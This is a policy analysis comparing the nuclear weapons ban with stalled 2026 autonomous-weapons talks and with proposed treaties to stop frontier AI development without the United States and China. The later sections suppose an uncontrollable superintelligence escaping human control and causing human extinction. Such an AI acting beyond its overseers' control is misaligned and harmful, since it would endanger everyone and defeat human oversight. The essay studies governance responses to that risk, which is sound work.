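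Some of the new weapons are late, but stigma does not seem to be the reason. America's next land-based missile, the Sentinel, is at least four years behind schedule and about 81 per cent over its original cost. Kristensen and Korda blame poor work by contractors and unrealistic planning. Russia's Sarmat missile is more than eight years late and has failed most of its test launches, and Western sanctions and the demands of the war in Ukraine have slowed the wider programme. If the ban were making nuclear weapons harder to build, one would expect reports of companies turning down contracts or parliaments refusing money because of it, but neither appears in these accounts.

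Larger arsenals do not refute supporters who expected slow progress, but they make it harder to argue that pressure for disarmament is building.

### Deeper among members, not wider

A norm can grow stronger when the states that already accept it commit themselves more deeply, or when it spreads to other states. There is reasonably good evidence that the treaty deepened the commitment of states that already accepted the norm.

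Since 2022 the treaty's parties have gone beyond their older promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and rejected nuclear deterrence. According to Parke, their 2023 declaration was the first time the members of a multilateral treaty had done so, and they repeated the position at the 2026 review conference. This position demands more of a government that had relied on general statements about a safer world, and it would make it embarrassing, as well as illegal, for that government to join a nuclear umbrella later.

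The treaty's supporters now also work together outside it. Ireland and New Zealand, both parties, led a 2024 General Assembly resolution that set up an independent scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war. France, Russia and Britain voted against it in committee, but the large majority in favour included many states outside the ban. In a speech to the review conference, the physicians' group IPPNW (2026) called the panel's work the first comprehensive UN study of its kind in nearly four decades, and said the World Health Organization would also update its assessment of the health effects. This work might have happened without the ban, because interest in the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons came first. But the treaty gave its supporters regular meetings and scientific advisers, which probably helped.

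Whether the treaty changed what its members do is less clear. Norwegian People's Aid judged that 152 states acted in line with all of the treaty's prohibitions in 2025, including all 74 that were then parties. The other 78 did so without having ratified it. The parties' willingness to pay for victims would be a better measure of commitment, and they have so far put off the trust fund.

Australia's abstention is nearly the only evidence of the second kind of strengthening, the norm's spread to states that have or rely on nuclear weapons. The NATO members that had observed the treaty's meetings stopped attending, two formerly neutral states joined the alliance, and several governments want more nuclear protection than they had in 2017.

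Supporters reply that norms take time. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor finds that the ban has fewer members than the other main treaties on weapons of mass destruction had at the same age, but that since the pandemic it has gained members at much the same pace as the NPT and the biological weapons treaty once did. That is a fair answer to anyone who expected nearly every state to have joined by now, but which states join matters as much as how many. Sweden, West Germany and Japan had all joined the NPT within eight years of its opening for signature, and all three could have built nuclear weapons and had seriously considered it. No member of the ban gave up a comparable option by joining.

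## Autonomous weapons: the same choice of forum in 2026

A conference in Geneva on autonomous weapons ended nine days before the nuclear ban's parties opened their review conference in New York. These weapons can select and attack targets without a human approving each attack. Nearly 100 countries wanted to negotiate binding rules, but Russia stopped them. Those countries now have to choose, as the ban's supporters did in 2016, between a forum where the main military powers have a veto and a treaty made without those powers. This is the closest current case for anyone considering a treaty on the most capable AI models without the countries that build them.

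### A convention that one state can stop

The talks take place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties. According to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026), each of the CCW's five protocols covers one category of weapon. The newest, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003.

The parties adopt protocols by consensus, so Russia can block a protocol for everyone, though it could instead let the others adopt one and not join it. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who argues that consensus has shifted "from an aspiration to a requirement without which action is impossible".

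The rule also applies to procedure, and on 12 and 13 November 2026 two annual meetings on the existing protocols ended without adopting their agendas. Russia would agree to proceed only if observers spoke at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner", and it wanted any party to be able to cut them off. Russia was targeting the European Union, which had used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine.

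Diplomats had discussed autonomous weapons for eight years by December 2021, when a review conference agreed only to continue the talks, according to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021). In 2023 the parties told a group of government experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding. In September 2025 Brazil announced, on behalf of 42 countries, that the draft elements were good enough to start negotiating. A year later more than 70 states agreed, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The experts settled on a text that month, including a definition of the weapons. Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign coalition, complained that the United States, Russia and their allies had tried to weaken the text, according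 to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that states negotiate a protocol in 25 days of meetings during 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days each in 2027 and 2028.

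*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority backed the 2028 deadline early in the conference, while only about a dozen states supported the one-year version. Counts of support for binding rules in general vary with which states are included. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 at the conference's midpoint, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Løvold elsewhere cites 130 countries, which must include some outside the convention, since it has only 128 parties.

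Russia blocked the agenda on Monday 16 November, so delegates continued informally, without observers. The proposed mandate shrank as the deadline approached.

| When | Proposed mandate |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same text, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
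| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The parties adopted the last version before dawn. The expert group will report in 2028, and its mandate does not commit anyone to a binding result.

Løvold holds Russia and the United States jointly responsible. Løvold's account of the drafts is detailed, but it appears in a newsletter of Lex International, a Geneva philanthropic group, and Løvold co-wrote the 2018 article that defended the nuclear ban's compatibility with the NPT. By contrast, Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's report, reports that diplomats told the newspaper Russia was filibustering while the American delegates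 were looking for wording that everyone could accept.

The United States, however, wanted weak language and had proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. But the 2:00 text already left open whether the instrument would be binding, and Russia is the only state reported to have refused it. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly had no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind. The United States may have been ready to negotiate a non-binding instrument, but because Russia refused, it did not have to show whether it would accept anything stronger.

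Several other governments had reservations but did not need to press them because of Russia's veto. According to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument". Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria made concessions in the last hours because, a Brazilian diplomat said, they feared leaving with nothing.

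### Four years of votes in New York

The same governments have also been voting on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly, whose First Committee has approved a resolution on them every year since 2023.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | That the secretary-general collect views and report |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Informal talks in New York in 2025 |
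| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | That the CCW complete the elements, with a view to future negotiations |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | That the CCW "advance to negotiations on an instrument" |

The 2023 and 2025 figures are from Stop Killer Robots, with those for 2025 in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The 2024 vote is in Klare, *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, and the 2026 vote is in Løvold (2026), *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The full Assembly adopted the 2023, 2024 and 2025 resolutions with 152, 166 and 164 states in favour, respectively.

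Support was already near its maximum in 2023 and has hardly changed since, but governments that voted for a report that year were voting for negotiations three years later. The five opponents in October 2026 were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea.

All four resolutions left any negotiating to the CCW. No state appears to have proposed that the Assembly itself convene a treaty conference, the step Austria and its partners proposed for nuclear weapons in 2016.

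### How the position compares with 2016

| | Nuclear weapons, late 2016 | Autonomous weapons, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First Committee vote | 123 to 38, for talks outside the blocked forum | 163 to 5, for talks inside it |
| Core states | Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa | Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama |
| Campaign | ICAN, with the Red Cross | Stop Killer Robots, with the Red Cross and the UN secretary-general |
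| Blocked forum | No treaty negotiated since 1996 | No new protocol since 2003 |
| Body that could vote | A working group, which recommended a conference | None |
| Main military powers | All nine boycotted the working group | Present and divided |

The majority was much larger in 2026, but the two votes were on different questions. A yes in 2016 meant going ahead without the nuclear-armed states, whereas a yes in 2026 meant asking for action in a forum where every opponent would keep a veto. A doubtful government therefore risked little by agreeing in 2026. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey were not among the five states that voted no, yet three weeks later they were resisting binding rules in Geneva. The 98 to 130 states that support a binding instrument are a better comparison, and their number is close to the 127 that had endorsed the Humanitarian Pledge by October 2016.

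Four of the core states also belonged to the core group for the nuclear ban, and their diplomats know how to take a subject out of a blocked forum. The present group also includes Belgium, which belongs to NATO, hosts American nuclear bombs and voted against the nuclear negotiations in 2016. Its membership gives the group a link to the alliance that the earlier one lacked.

Campaigners also start from a stronger position. In 2023 the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross jointly called for new law, and the secretary-general set a deadline of 2026. At a New York forum in September 2026, ministers and UN officials asked for negotiations to begin in November, according to Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). The forum's sponsors included six governments, the Red Cross committee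 and the institute itself. The institute also helped to produce a poll in which 94 per cent of British respondents supported a treaty. People who support a treaty in a survey may not care much about it, as Japan's experience with the nuclear ban suggests.

The treaty's supporters lack a body like the working group of 2016, which voted by majority to recommend a conference. The informal talks that the Assembly arranged in New York for 2025 are the nearest equivalent, but they had no mandate to draft a treaty.

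### Weapons that are spreading and hard to define

Autonomous weapons are much easier to obtain than nuclear weapons. *The Machines Aren't Waiting*, by the Canadian disarmament group Project Ploughshares, notes that both sides in Ukraine have used AI-assisted drones for surveillance, targeting and attack. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026.

This makes a treaty without the main powers more useful in one respect. Its members would give up weapons they could otherwise buy or build, so the treaty could change what their own armies do even if Russia and the United States never joined. For the same reason, governments would think harder before joining.

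A definition is also harder to write. Everyone can recognise a nuclear explosion, but autonomy comes in degrees and depends largely on software. The same drone might wait for an operator's approval on one mission and attack without it on the next, and an inspector could not tell which by looking at it. Defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles may have to react faster than a person can, and most governments would want to keep them. The text of September 2026 gives negotiators a starting point, and states could take it to another forum.

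The military powers are less united than the nuclear-armed states were against the nuclear ban. According to the Guardian, China, Iran and European and NATO states including Ukraine expressed support for a new protocol or willingness to have one. The same report lists France and Germany among those that wanted a non-binding agreement, so "willingness" probably covers a wide range of positions. China's position is also uncertain. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, notes that China, like Israel, Russia and the United States, had refused by February 2026 to sign a joint declaration on military AI.

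Some of this openness may also depend on the forum. A government that would accept limits in a protocol negotiated with Russia might reject the same limits in a treaty that did not bind Russia. Ukraine is the obvious example. The five NATO members that left the landmine treaty in 2025 and 2026 gave much the same reason for leaving.

### The case for leaving

Campaigners were already considering a separate process after the 2021 conference failed. Amnesty International UK wrote then that a powerful minority was blocking the majority, as had happened before the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. On the eve of the 2026 conference, Grete Herlofson, secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, doubted that Russia and the United States would accept any legal limits in the CCW and urged Norway and others to prepare a "parallel process" modelled on those two treaties. After the conference,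 Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people would have to turn to another forum.

They mainly argue that the new mandate repeats the old problem. The experts must agree by consensus on the instrument, and the parties must agree again before it can become a protocol, so Russia could spend two years in the talks and then refuse the result. Stop Killer Robots had urged states to reject a mandate without a specified outcome, which it said would be "a meaningless waste of resources", but states accepted one.

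Time is a second reason. Armies are already using these weapons and will find it harder to give them up once they have built tactics around them. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, told the Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. The nuclear ban went from mandate to adoption in less time than that, though its drafters left the hardest technical questions for later.

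The CCW also lacks about a third of UN members, and on the last day the Egyptian delegation shouted at the chair over the exclusion of non-members from the negotiations. Human Rights Watch (2024) had already recommended the General Assembly as "an inclusive and accessible forum" to which any UN member could contribute.

### The case for staying

Switzerland called the mandate "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament" (quoted in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Its ambassador had presided over the conference, so it had reason to praise the result, but the new mandate does go a little further than the 2023 one. The experts are now supposed to work out an instrument, whereas before they were only supposed to formulate elements of one.

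Russia argues that work in other forums damages the CCW. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023) records Russia's statement to the committee that the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons sought to undermine what states had built under the CCW. The nuclear-weapon states made the same objection to the Oslo conference ten years earlier. Russia's objection would be more convincing if it had not just prevented two CCW meetings from adopting an agenda.

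The treaty's supporters had a better reason to stay in the CCW. The states with the most advanced autonomous weapons take part in it, and any rule they accept would restrain the armies most likely to use them. The 42 countries of 2025 said they were ready to negotiate "within the CCW", but they said this before the November failure. Belgium had warned in October that such a failure would significantly weaken confidence in the forum. Most of the public calls to leave have come from campaigners and Red Cross officials, and governments may still be deciding.

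Staying makes sense if Russia's position might change by 2028, but its delegation gave little sign of that when it refused to accept the word "negotiate", even for an instrument that might bind nobody. An outside treaty would be most useful if countries with capable armies joined, such as France, Germany or Ukraine. It could then change what many armies do, as the landmine treaty did. If those countries stayed out, its members would mostly be states that were not planning to use such weapons, much like the members of the nuclear ban.

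The expert group can keep meeting while supporters draft a treaty elsewhere. A willing government could host the first conference without any UN vote, as Norway did in Oslo. If supporters prefer a UN mandate, they could seek one in the First Committee, which normally votes in October and November. A resolution in late 2027 could open negotiations in 2028, the year the experts are due to report.

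## An AI treaty without the frontier AI states

The Geneva talks are about how armies use AI. No diplomatic conference is negotiating limits on how capable AI models may become, although several groups have drafted or proposed treaties on the subject. American and Chinese companies build almost all of the most capable models, so the United States and China are the frontier AI states. A treaty without them would start in much the same position as the nuclear ban.

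Most of the proposals are meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built such a system, but supporters of a treaty fear that people could not control it and that it might cause human extinction. They disagree about which states should start the treaty.

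### A coalition of middle powers

One proposal, published in late 2025, is meant for middle powers, states with economic or diplomatic weight that are not superpowers. These countries can neither win a race to superintelligence nor stop one alone. Without an agreement, the best they can do is ally with a superpower and hope that it respects their sovereignty after it wins, which the proposal calls the "Vassal's Wager". Even that works only if the superpower keeps control of its own AI, which its allies can do little to ensure.

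Under the proposal, middle powers would accept limits and inspections themselves and then press all other states to do the same. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent, since its members restrict trade in certain chemicals with states outside it.

The penalties would increase as an outsider's research became more dangerous. Members would first tighten export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally cut the outsider off from their economies. They would agree in advance which research triggered which penalty, and would act together. An outsider would therefore know what to expect, and would find it harder to single out one member for retaliation. Parties to the nuclear ban can criticise France or Russia, but the treaty does not oblige them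 to penalise either.

The drafters also want members to be able to use force, which would mean threatening two nuclear-armed states. The proposal would treat the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, so that members could claim a right of self-defence. This is its weakest legal claim. The UN Charter preserves that right "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments and lawyers extend it to imminent attacks, but training a model is not an attack, and the case for force would depend on a disputed forecast of what the model might do. Members could adopt this reading among themselves but could not impose it on non-members, and the Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it.

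A coalition could drop the clause on self-defence and keep the economic measures. It would then have no effective response to a superpower that was willing to bear any economic cost, a possibility the drafters take seriously.

### The United States and China first

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that has long warned about superintelligence. In their draft, the United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit other states with significant power or with leverage over AI development. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the draft as a bilateral agreement between the two countries.

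The draft would prohibit any training run that used more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The upper limit is low enough to have prohibited the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which Scher and colleagues estimate used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The draft also restricts some research on algorithms, because better algorithms let developers build more capable models with the same computing power. Governments would locate existing AI chips, gather them in monitored sites and track new ones from the factory.

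The main reason to start with the United States and China is that other developers would take longer to catch up if both stopped. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer might need a couple of years. They expect nearly all other states to follow if both join, because most countries with many advanced chips depend on trade with one or both.

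That is convincing about who could enforce a halt, but it does not explain how to get the two governments to agree to one. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist. Their route has the main weakness of the step-by-step approach to nuclear disarmament, which is that the states the treaty would restrict most decide whether it begins.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) replies that rivals have often joined forces against a greater danger. Britain and the Soviet Union fought Germany together, and Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to resist Japan. But Germany and Japan had already invaded when these alliances formed, while the danger from superintelligence is a prediction that many officials do not accept. MIRI grants that the threat may not look clear or external, and expects it to become clearer with time. *Wouldn't some nations reject a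 ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that any country that understood the threat would want to sign. If so, the difficult task is to persuade countries that the threat is real, and a draft treaty can only help a little with that.

Chatham House, a British think tank, considers cooperation on AI nearly impossible at present and thinks a durable system may emerge only after a crisis. A treaty text prepared in advance would be useful then, but it would come too late if the crisis were a loss of control over a superintelligent system.

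### A prohibition meant to set a norm

A group of willing states could instead renounce superintelligence, without sanctioning outsiders or relying on a superpower to lead, and hope that other states adopt the rule. This is the closest equivalent to the nuclear ban. It does not seem to have a draft text as detailed as those for the other two.

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, comes close to proposing such a treaty in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. He wants Britain to prohibit the development of superintelligence on its own soil and then build a coalition of states for a global prohibition. The article compares AI with nuclear weapons at length but does not mention the nuclear ban. Browne had also signed a 2025 public call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that developers can build it safely and the public consents.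 According to the Future of Life Institute, the signatories include Beatrice Fihn, who led ICAN during the ban negotiations. The institute said in *ICAN Wins Nobel Peace Prize* (2017) that it had worked with ICAN on the campaign for the ban.

Few writers on AI treaties cite the nuclear ban as a model. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The most common examples are the failed 1946 American plan for international control, the NPT, the IAEA and the treaties between Washington and Moscow. FIIA's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a Finnish briefing paper, discusses how a treaty can stigmatise dangerous technology, but its example is the NPT.

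Two exceptions use the ban for narrower purposes. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, includes it in a comparison of how states can leave treaties. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, attributed the nuclear ban to evidence of humanitarian risk and saw no comparable evidence for AI. There is more evidence of danger now. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, quotes an American general who said that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of his organisation's classified systems within hours. But this shows that AI can be a powerful weapon for hackers, not that it could escape human control. The campaign for an AI treaty also has no equivalent of the survivors of Hiroshima.

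Stigma might work better against AI than against nuclear weapons in one respect. According to MIRI, only a relatively small number of researchers can advance the most capable models. They can usually change employers, and many could work in other countries or on other subjects. If a treaty made work on superintelligence disreputable, companies might find it harder to recruit them. Nuclear weapons programmes also need specialists, but they can rely on established designs, whereas a company trying to build superintelligence needs new discoveries.

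### A worked example: reaching 20 per cent

The middle-power agreement would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20 per cent of both world GDP and world population. Until then, states could sign without bearing the costs of a trade conflict or directly antagonising either superpower.

World GDP was about $117 trillion in 2025, according to the International Monetary Fund, and the UN put the population at about 8.2 billion. The coalition would therefore need roughly $23.4 trillion in GDP and 1.65 billion people. The 27 countries of the European Union had about $21.1 trillion and 450 million people, and India had about $4.1 trillion and 1.46 billion people. Together they had $25.2 trillion and 1.91 billion people, enough to meet both thresholds.

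The table compares this coalition with three other groups, using rounded figures for 2025. The last two columns apply two different rules for entry into force. One is the nuclear ban's rule, which requires ratification by any 50 states. The other requires ratification by the United States and China specifically, as the test-ban treaty does for 44 named states.

| Members | States | Share of GDP | Share of population | 20% thresholds | 50 ratifications | US and China named |
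|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU and India | 28 | 22% | 23% | In force | Not in force | Not in force |
| EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea | 32 | 30% | 9% | Not in force | Not in force | Not in force |
| The 32 states above, with Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa | 37 | 35% | 21% | In force | Not in force | Not in force |
| The nuclear ban's parties | 75 | About 9% | About 21% | Not in force | In force | Not in force |

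Rich countries would find the population threshold harder to meet than the GDP threshold. They could not reach it without India or several other large developing countries, so the coalition would have to include states with very different interests. By contrast, the nuclear ban's parties have enough people but less than half of the required GDP, so under the 20 per cent rule their treaty would not yet have taken effect.

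The coalition that is simplest in theory may be among the hardest to form. India boycotted the nuclear ban negotiations. Dye (2026) writes in *The Chances for a “Middle Powers” Strategic Alignment Don’t Look Good* that India avoids relying on a single partner and maintains relations with rival powers, buying American weapons while staying friendly with Russia. He also writes that many former colonies see legally binding treaties as a possible threat to their autonomy, and he doubts that a middle-power coalition could agree on any rules for AI. The European Union would also need agreement among its own members, which is usually slow.

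A 50-ratification rule would be easier to satisfy but would be a poor measure of a coalition's strength. The 50 least populous UN members have well under 1 per cent of the world's people. Their ratifications could bring a norm-setting treaty into force, since such a treaty requires little of them and each new member strengthens it somewhat. But if they had promised to embargo the United States, they would face retaliation before they could influence American policy.

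Naming the United States and China would give each a veto over whether the treaty took effect, which would defeat the purpose of a treaty meant to pressure them. Naming them would suit the MIRI draft much better, because neither government is likely to stop its own companies unless the other does so at the same time.

GDP and population also do not measure the most important form of leverage, which is control over the supply of advanced chips. The Netherlands has about 1 per cent of world GDP and 0.2 per cent of the population, but the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. A coalition of the EU and India would include ASML but not the Taiwanese factories that use its machines or the South Korean companies that make much of the specialised memory. The drafters could require those suppliers' governments to join before the penalties began. Taiwan does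 not belong to the UN and most governments do not recognise it as a state, so it would probably need a separate arrangement, to which China would object.

### Chips and the machines that make them

Control of the supply chain is the strongest reason to think an AI treaty could do more than the nuclear ban. According to MIRI, American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the great majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them, in only a couple of plants. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron dominate the market for high-bandwidth memory. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) adds that Europe, Japan and South Korea supply optics, measuring equipment, wafers and other materials that American technology depends on.

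The nuclear ban's members have nothing comparable to withhold. Kazakhstan, a party, produces more uranium than any other country, but the states with the largest arsenals already have more warhead material than they need. Existing warheads would remain even if every party stopped trading with the nuclear weapons industry.

Even if all the suppliers joined, their leverage would be limited. After a cut-off, companies could keep training models on the chips already in data centres. MIRI expects those chips to wear out and become obsolete, but that would take years. The United States also supplies parts and software for the machines that allies might refuse to sell it. Brookings notes that American export rules already cover some equipment made abroad with American technology. Washington could therefore respond by disrupting its allies' production.

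A cut-off would also hurt the United States more than China, because export controls already limit China's access to the most advanced equipment and China is slowly building its own supply chain. A coalition that slowed American companies and left Chinese ones roughly where they were might reduce the American lead without stopping the race. This is one reason Washington would probably see the coalition as hostile.

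Brookings opposes middle powers using their position to apply any pressure, because that would invite the confrontation they should avoid. It recommends using mutual dependence as a reason for both sides to show restraint. However, its strategy aims to keep middle powers from becoming subordinate, not to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

### A capability that nobody has built

The nuclear ban was meant to make states give up weapons they already had and relied on, whereas a superintelligence treaty would require them not to build something. This difference mostly favours the AI treaty. No state has a superintelligence to dismantle, and no alliance has a defence doctrine that requires one. If the treaty worked, nobody would ever have to prove that a former possessor had destroyed every copy.

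The incentives could also be better for an AI treaty. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a MIRI researcher points out that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over its opponents, while an uncontrollable superintelligence would also destroy whoever built it. A government that believed this would have a selfish reason to stop development even if its rivals continued. It would probably still want to stop those rivals, because their superintelligence would kill its people too.

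But governments disagree about the premise. A government that expects to control superintelligence may see it as the largest military and economic advantage in history. It could also acknowledge some risk but decide that losing to a rival would be worse. Such a government has a reason to hurry because the capability does not exist yet.

A prohibition also needs a threshold that developers can recognise before they cross it. Scher and colleagues base theirs on computing power because inspectors can measure it, but it is only an indirect measure of capability. Finke observes that better algorithms and training data would allow progress to continue under a fixed limit. The parties would therefore have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research directly, which is much harder to check. They would also have to define "superintelligence", whereas nuclear negotiators could leave "nuclear weapon"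 undefined without much trouble.

### How fast the treaty would have to work

Supporters of the nuclear ban could wait for stigma to develop. The treaty took effect nearly eleven years after the Red Cross speech of 2010, and it will still have succeeded if it helps to eliminate nuclear weapons in 2060.

A superintelligence treaty that took as long might be useless. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median forecasts for when AI will automate its own research range from 2028 to 2033. Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, warns that within a few years the necessary computing resources could become too small to monitor. The short time available counts heavily against a treaty that relies only on a norm. It also weakens the middle-power proposal, because threats of economic isolation work best before the superpowers believe they are close to winning.

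A party to the nuclear ban must give 12 months' notice before withdrawing. Finke recommends only four months for an agreement to limit frontier AI, because a company has built a large data centre in about that time. If an outsider suddenly began to catch up, a member with a longer notice period could lose its lead before it was free to respond. But a short period would let a member stop complying soon after it changed its mind. The MIRI draft would instead give a departing state 12 months to help disable its large chip clusters, and other members could still act against it afterwards if it pursued superintelligence.

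### Companies as the targets

Outsiders have more ways to put pressure on AI development than on nuclear weapons programmes. Private companies make parts for nuclear weapons, but governments buy the weapons and decide what to do with them. In AI, companies choose most of the research goals and sell the results around the world. Brookings notes that European regulators have already changed how large American technology companies behave by setting conditions on access to the European market. If a coalition with a fifth of the world economy banned imports of their AI products, these companies would lose customers, and their investors would notice sooner than a defence ministry would.

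AI companies also have more at stake than nuclear weapons contractors. Brookings expects five American technology companies to make more than $700 billion in capital investments in 2026, much of it for AI. MIRI predicts that companies outside the coalition would lobby their governments against joining, and that companies inside it would complain about competitors with fewer rules. Unlike most nuclear weapons contractors, AI companies expect their product to transform the whole economy, and they can offer voters and ministers a share of the benefits.

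The companies also answer to their home governments. In June 2026, Brookings reports, the US government required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. An American company would almost certainly obey the US government if a foreign coalition ordered it to stop its research and the US government told it to continue. Pressure on companies could still change what they wanted their own government to do, so this difference helps a coalition, but less than the size of the market suggests.

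### Checking from outside

Without the United States and China, members would have no right to enter the most important data centres, but they could still get some information about them. Miotti points out that the largest centres use as much power as small cities and are visible from space. The Federation of American Scientists used freely available satellite images to map the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates. Governments that export chips, memory and manufacturing equipment also know a good deal about where these go.

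Satellites cannot show what the chips are doing. The same chips can answer customers' questions or train a new model, and the monitoring that Scher and colleagues propose would require access to the sites to distinguish the two. Research is even easier to hide. Hatz notes that chips, unlike nuclear material, do not emit radiation that inspectors can detect, and that somebody could copy a trained model and send it abroad.

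A coalition monitoring from outside could therefore detect that a superpower was building on a dangerous scale, but could not reliably establish that it had crossed a particular threshold. This matters most for the proposal with automatic penalties, because its members would have to agree, probably on incomplete intelligence, that a state had triggered them. The nuclear ban avoids this problem because it has no penalties to trigger and every nuclear-armed state except Israel openly acknowledges having the weapons.

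An agreement that included both the United States and China would be easier to verify, because each could insist on access as a condition of its own restraint. Verification is therefore a much stronger argument for including them from the start than for beginning without them.

### Retaliation and defection

NATO members that joined the nuclear ban would have risked losing American nuclear protection. Those that joined an AI coalition could lose it too if Washington were angry enough, along with access to chips, models and cloud services. Hospitals, banks and armies increasingly depend on this technology every day, whereas nuclear protection is important only in a crisis. Allies' dependence on the United States is therefore a greater obstacle to an AI treaty than it was to the nuclear ban.

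According to Brookings, Washington might react even to a much milder effort by middle powers to build some of their own AI capacity. It could attach conditions to chip licences, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, put tariffs on semiconductors or use security relationships to discourage participation. American officials have already considered making partners choose between groups. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led group for AI supply chains with 24 signatories, including the EU, Japan and South Korea. Under the draft, signatories could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Nobody has confirmed that the department sent it.

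Supporters of the coalition would answer that its members would absorb retaliation together. Brookings suggests practical preparations for its own milder plan, such as stockpiling chips, buying from several suppliers and making it easier to move computing work between cloud companies. These steps would help members get through a dispute lasting some months, but they would not replace Nvidia. Japan's main national project for industrial AI plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips.

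The losses would also be uneven. The Netherlands would lose sales of chip-making equipment and South Korea would lose sales of memory chips, while a member without a chip industry would mostly lose access to foreign AI services. A serious agreement would need a fund to compensate the members whose exports gave the coalition its power. The nuclear ban's parties have not managed to finance a fund for victims, but an AI coalition that included the EU would have far more money.

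Critics of the proposal have also pointed out that Washington could target coalition members individually. It could offer one government cheap access to its best models and threaten another with tariffs, making early defection attractive to both. China has its own means of persuasion. One of the drafters conceded that the first version did not address this, and suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect. Such penalties might hold a coalition together, but they would also discourage states from joining. The drafter's better answer was that leaders would have to be convinced of the danger. A government that expected superintelligence to end its country's independence, even in the best case, would be harder to buy off.

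Another objection is that American or Chinese leaders might accept enormous economic losses for a chance of decisive power if they thought superintelligence was two to five years away. The drafters reply that sanctions could still slow the work and give middle powers time to prepare military threats. A slowdown is plausible, especially if chip supplies stopped. But a government prepared to lose much of its trade would probably also be prepared to defy military threats it thought were a bluff, and few middle powers could risk misjudging this.

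A rival strategy would use the same leverage to gain access to advanced AI. An essay from Forethought, a research group, advises democratic middle powers to help the United States stay ahead of China in return for guaranteed use of the best American models. If the United States refused, the essay says, they should be ready to sell chips and equipment to China instead. It also says they could demand a pause, but that the United States might refuse.

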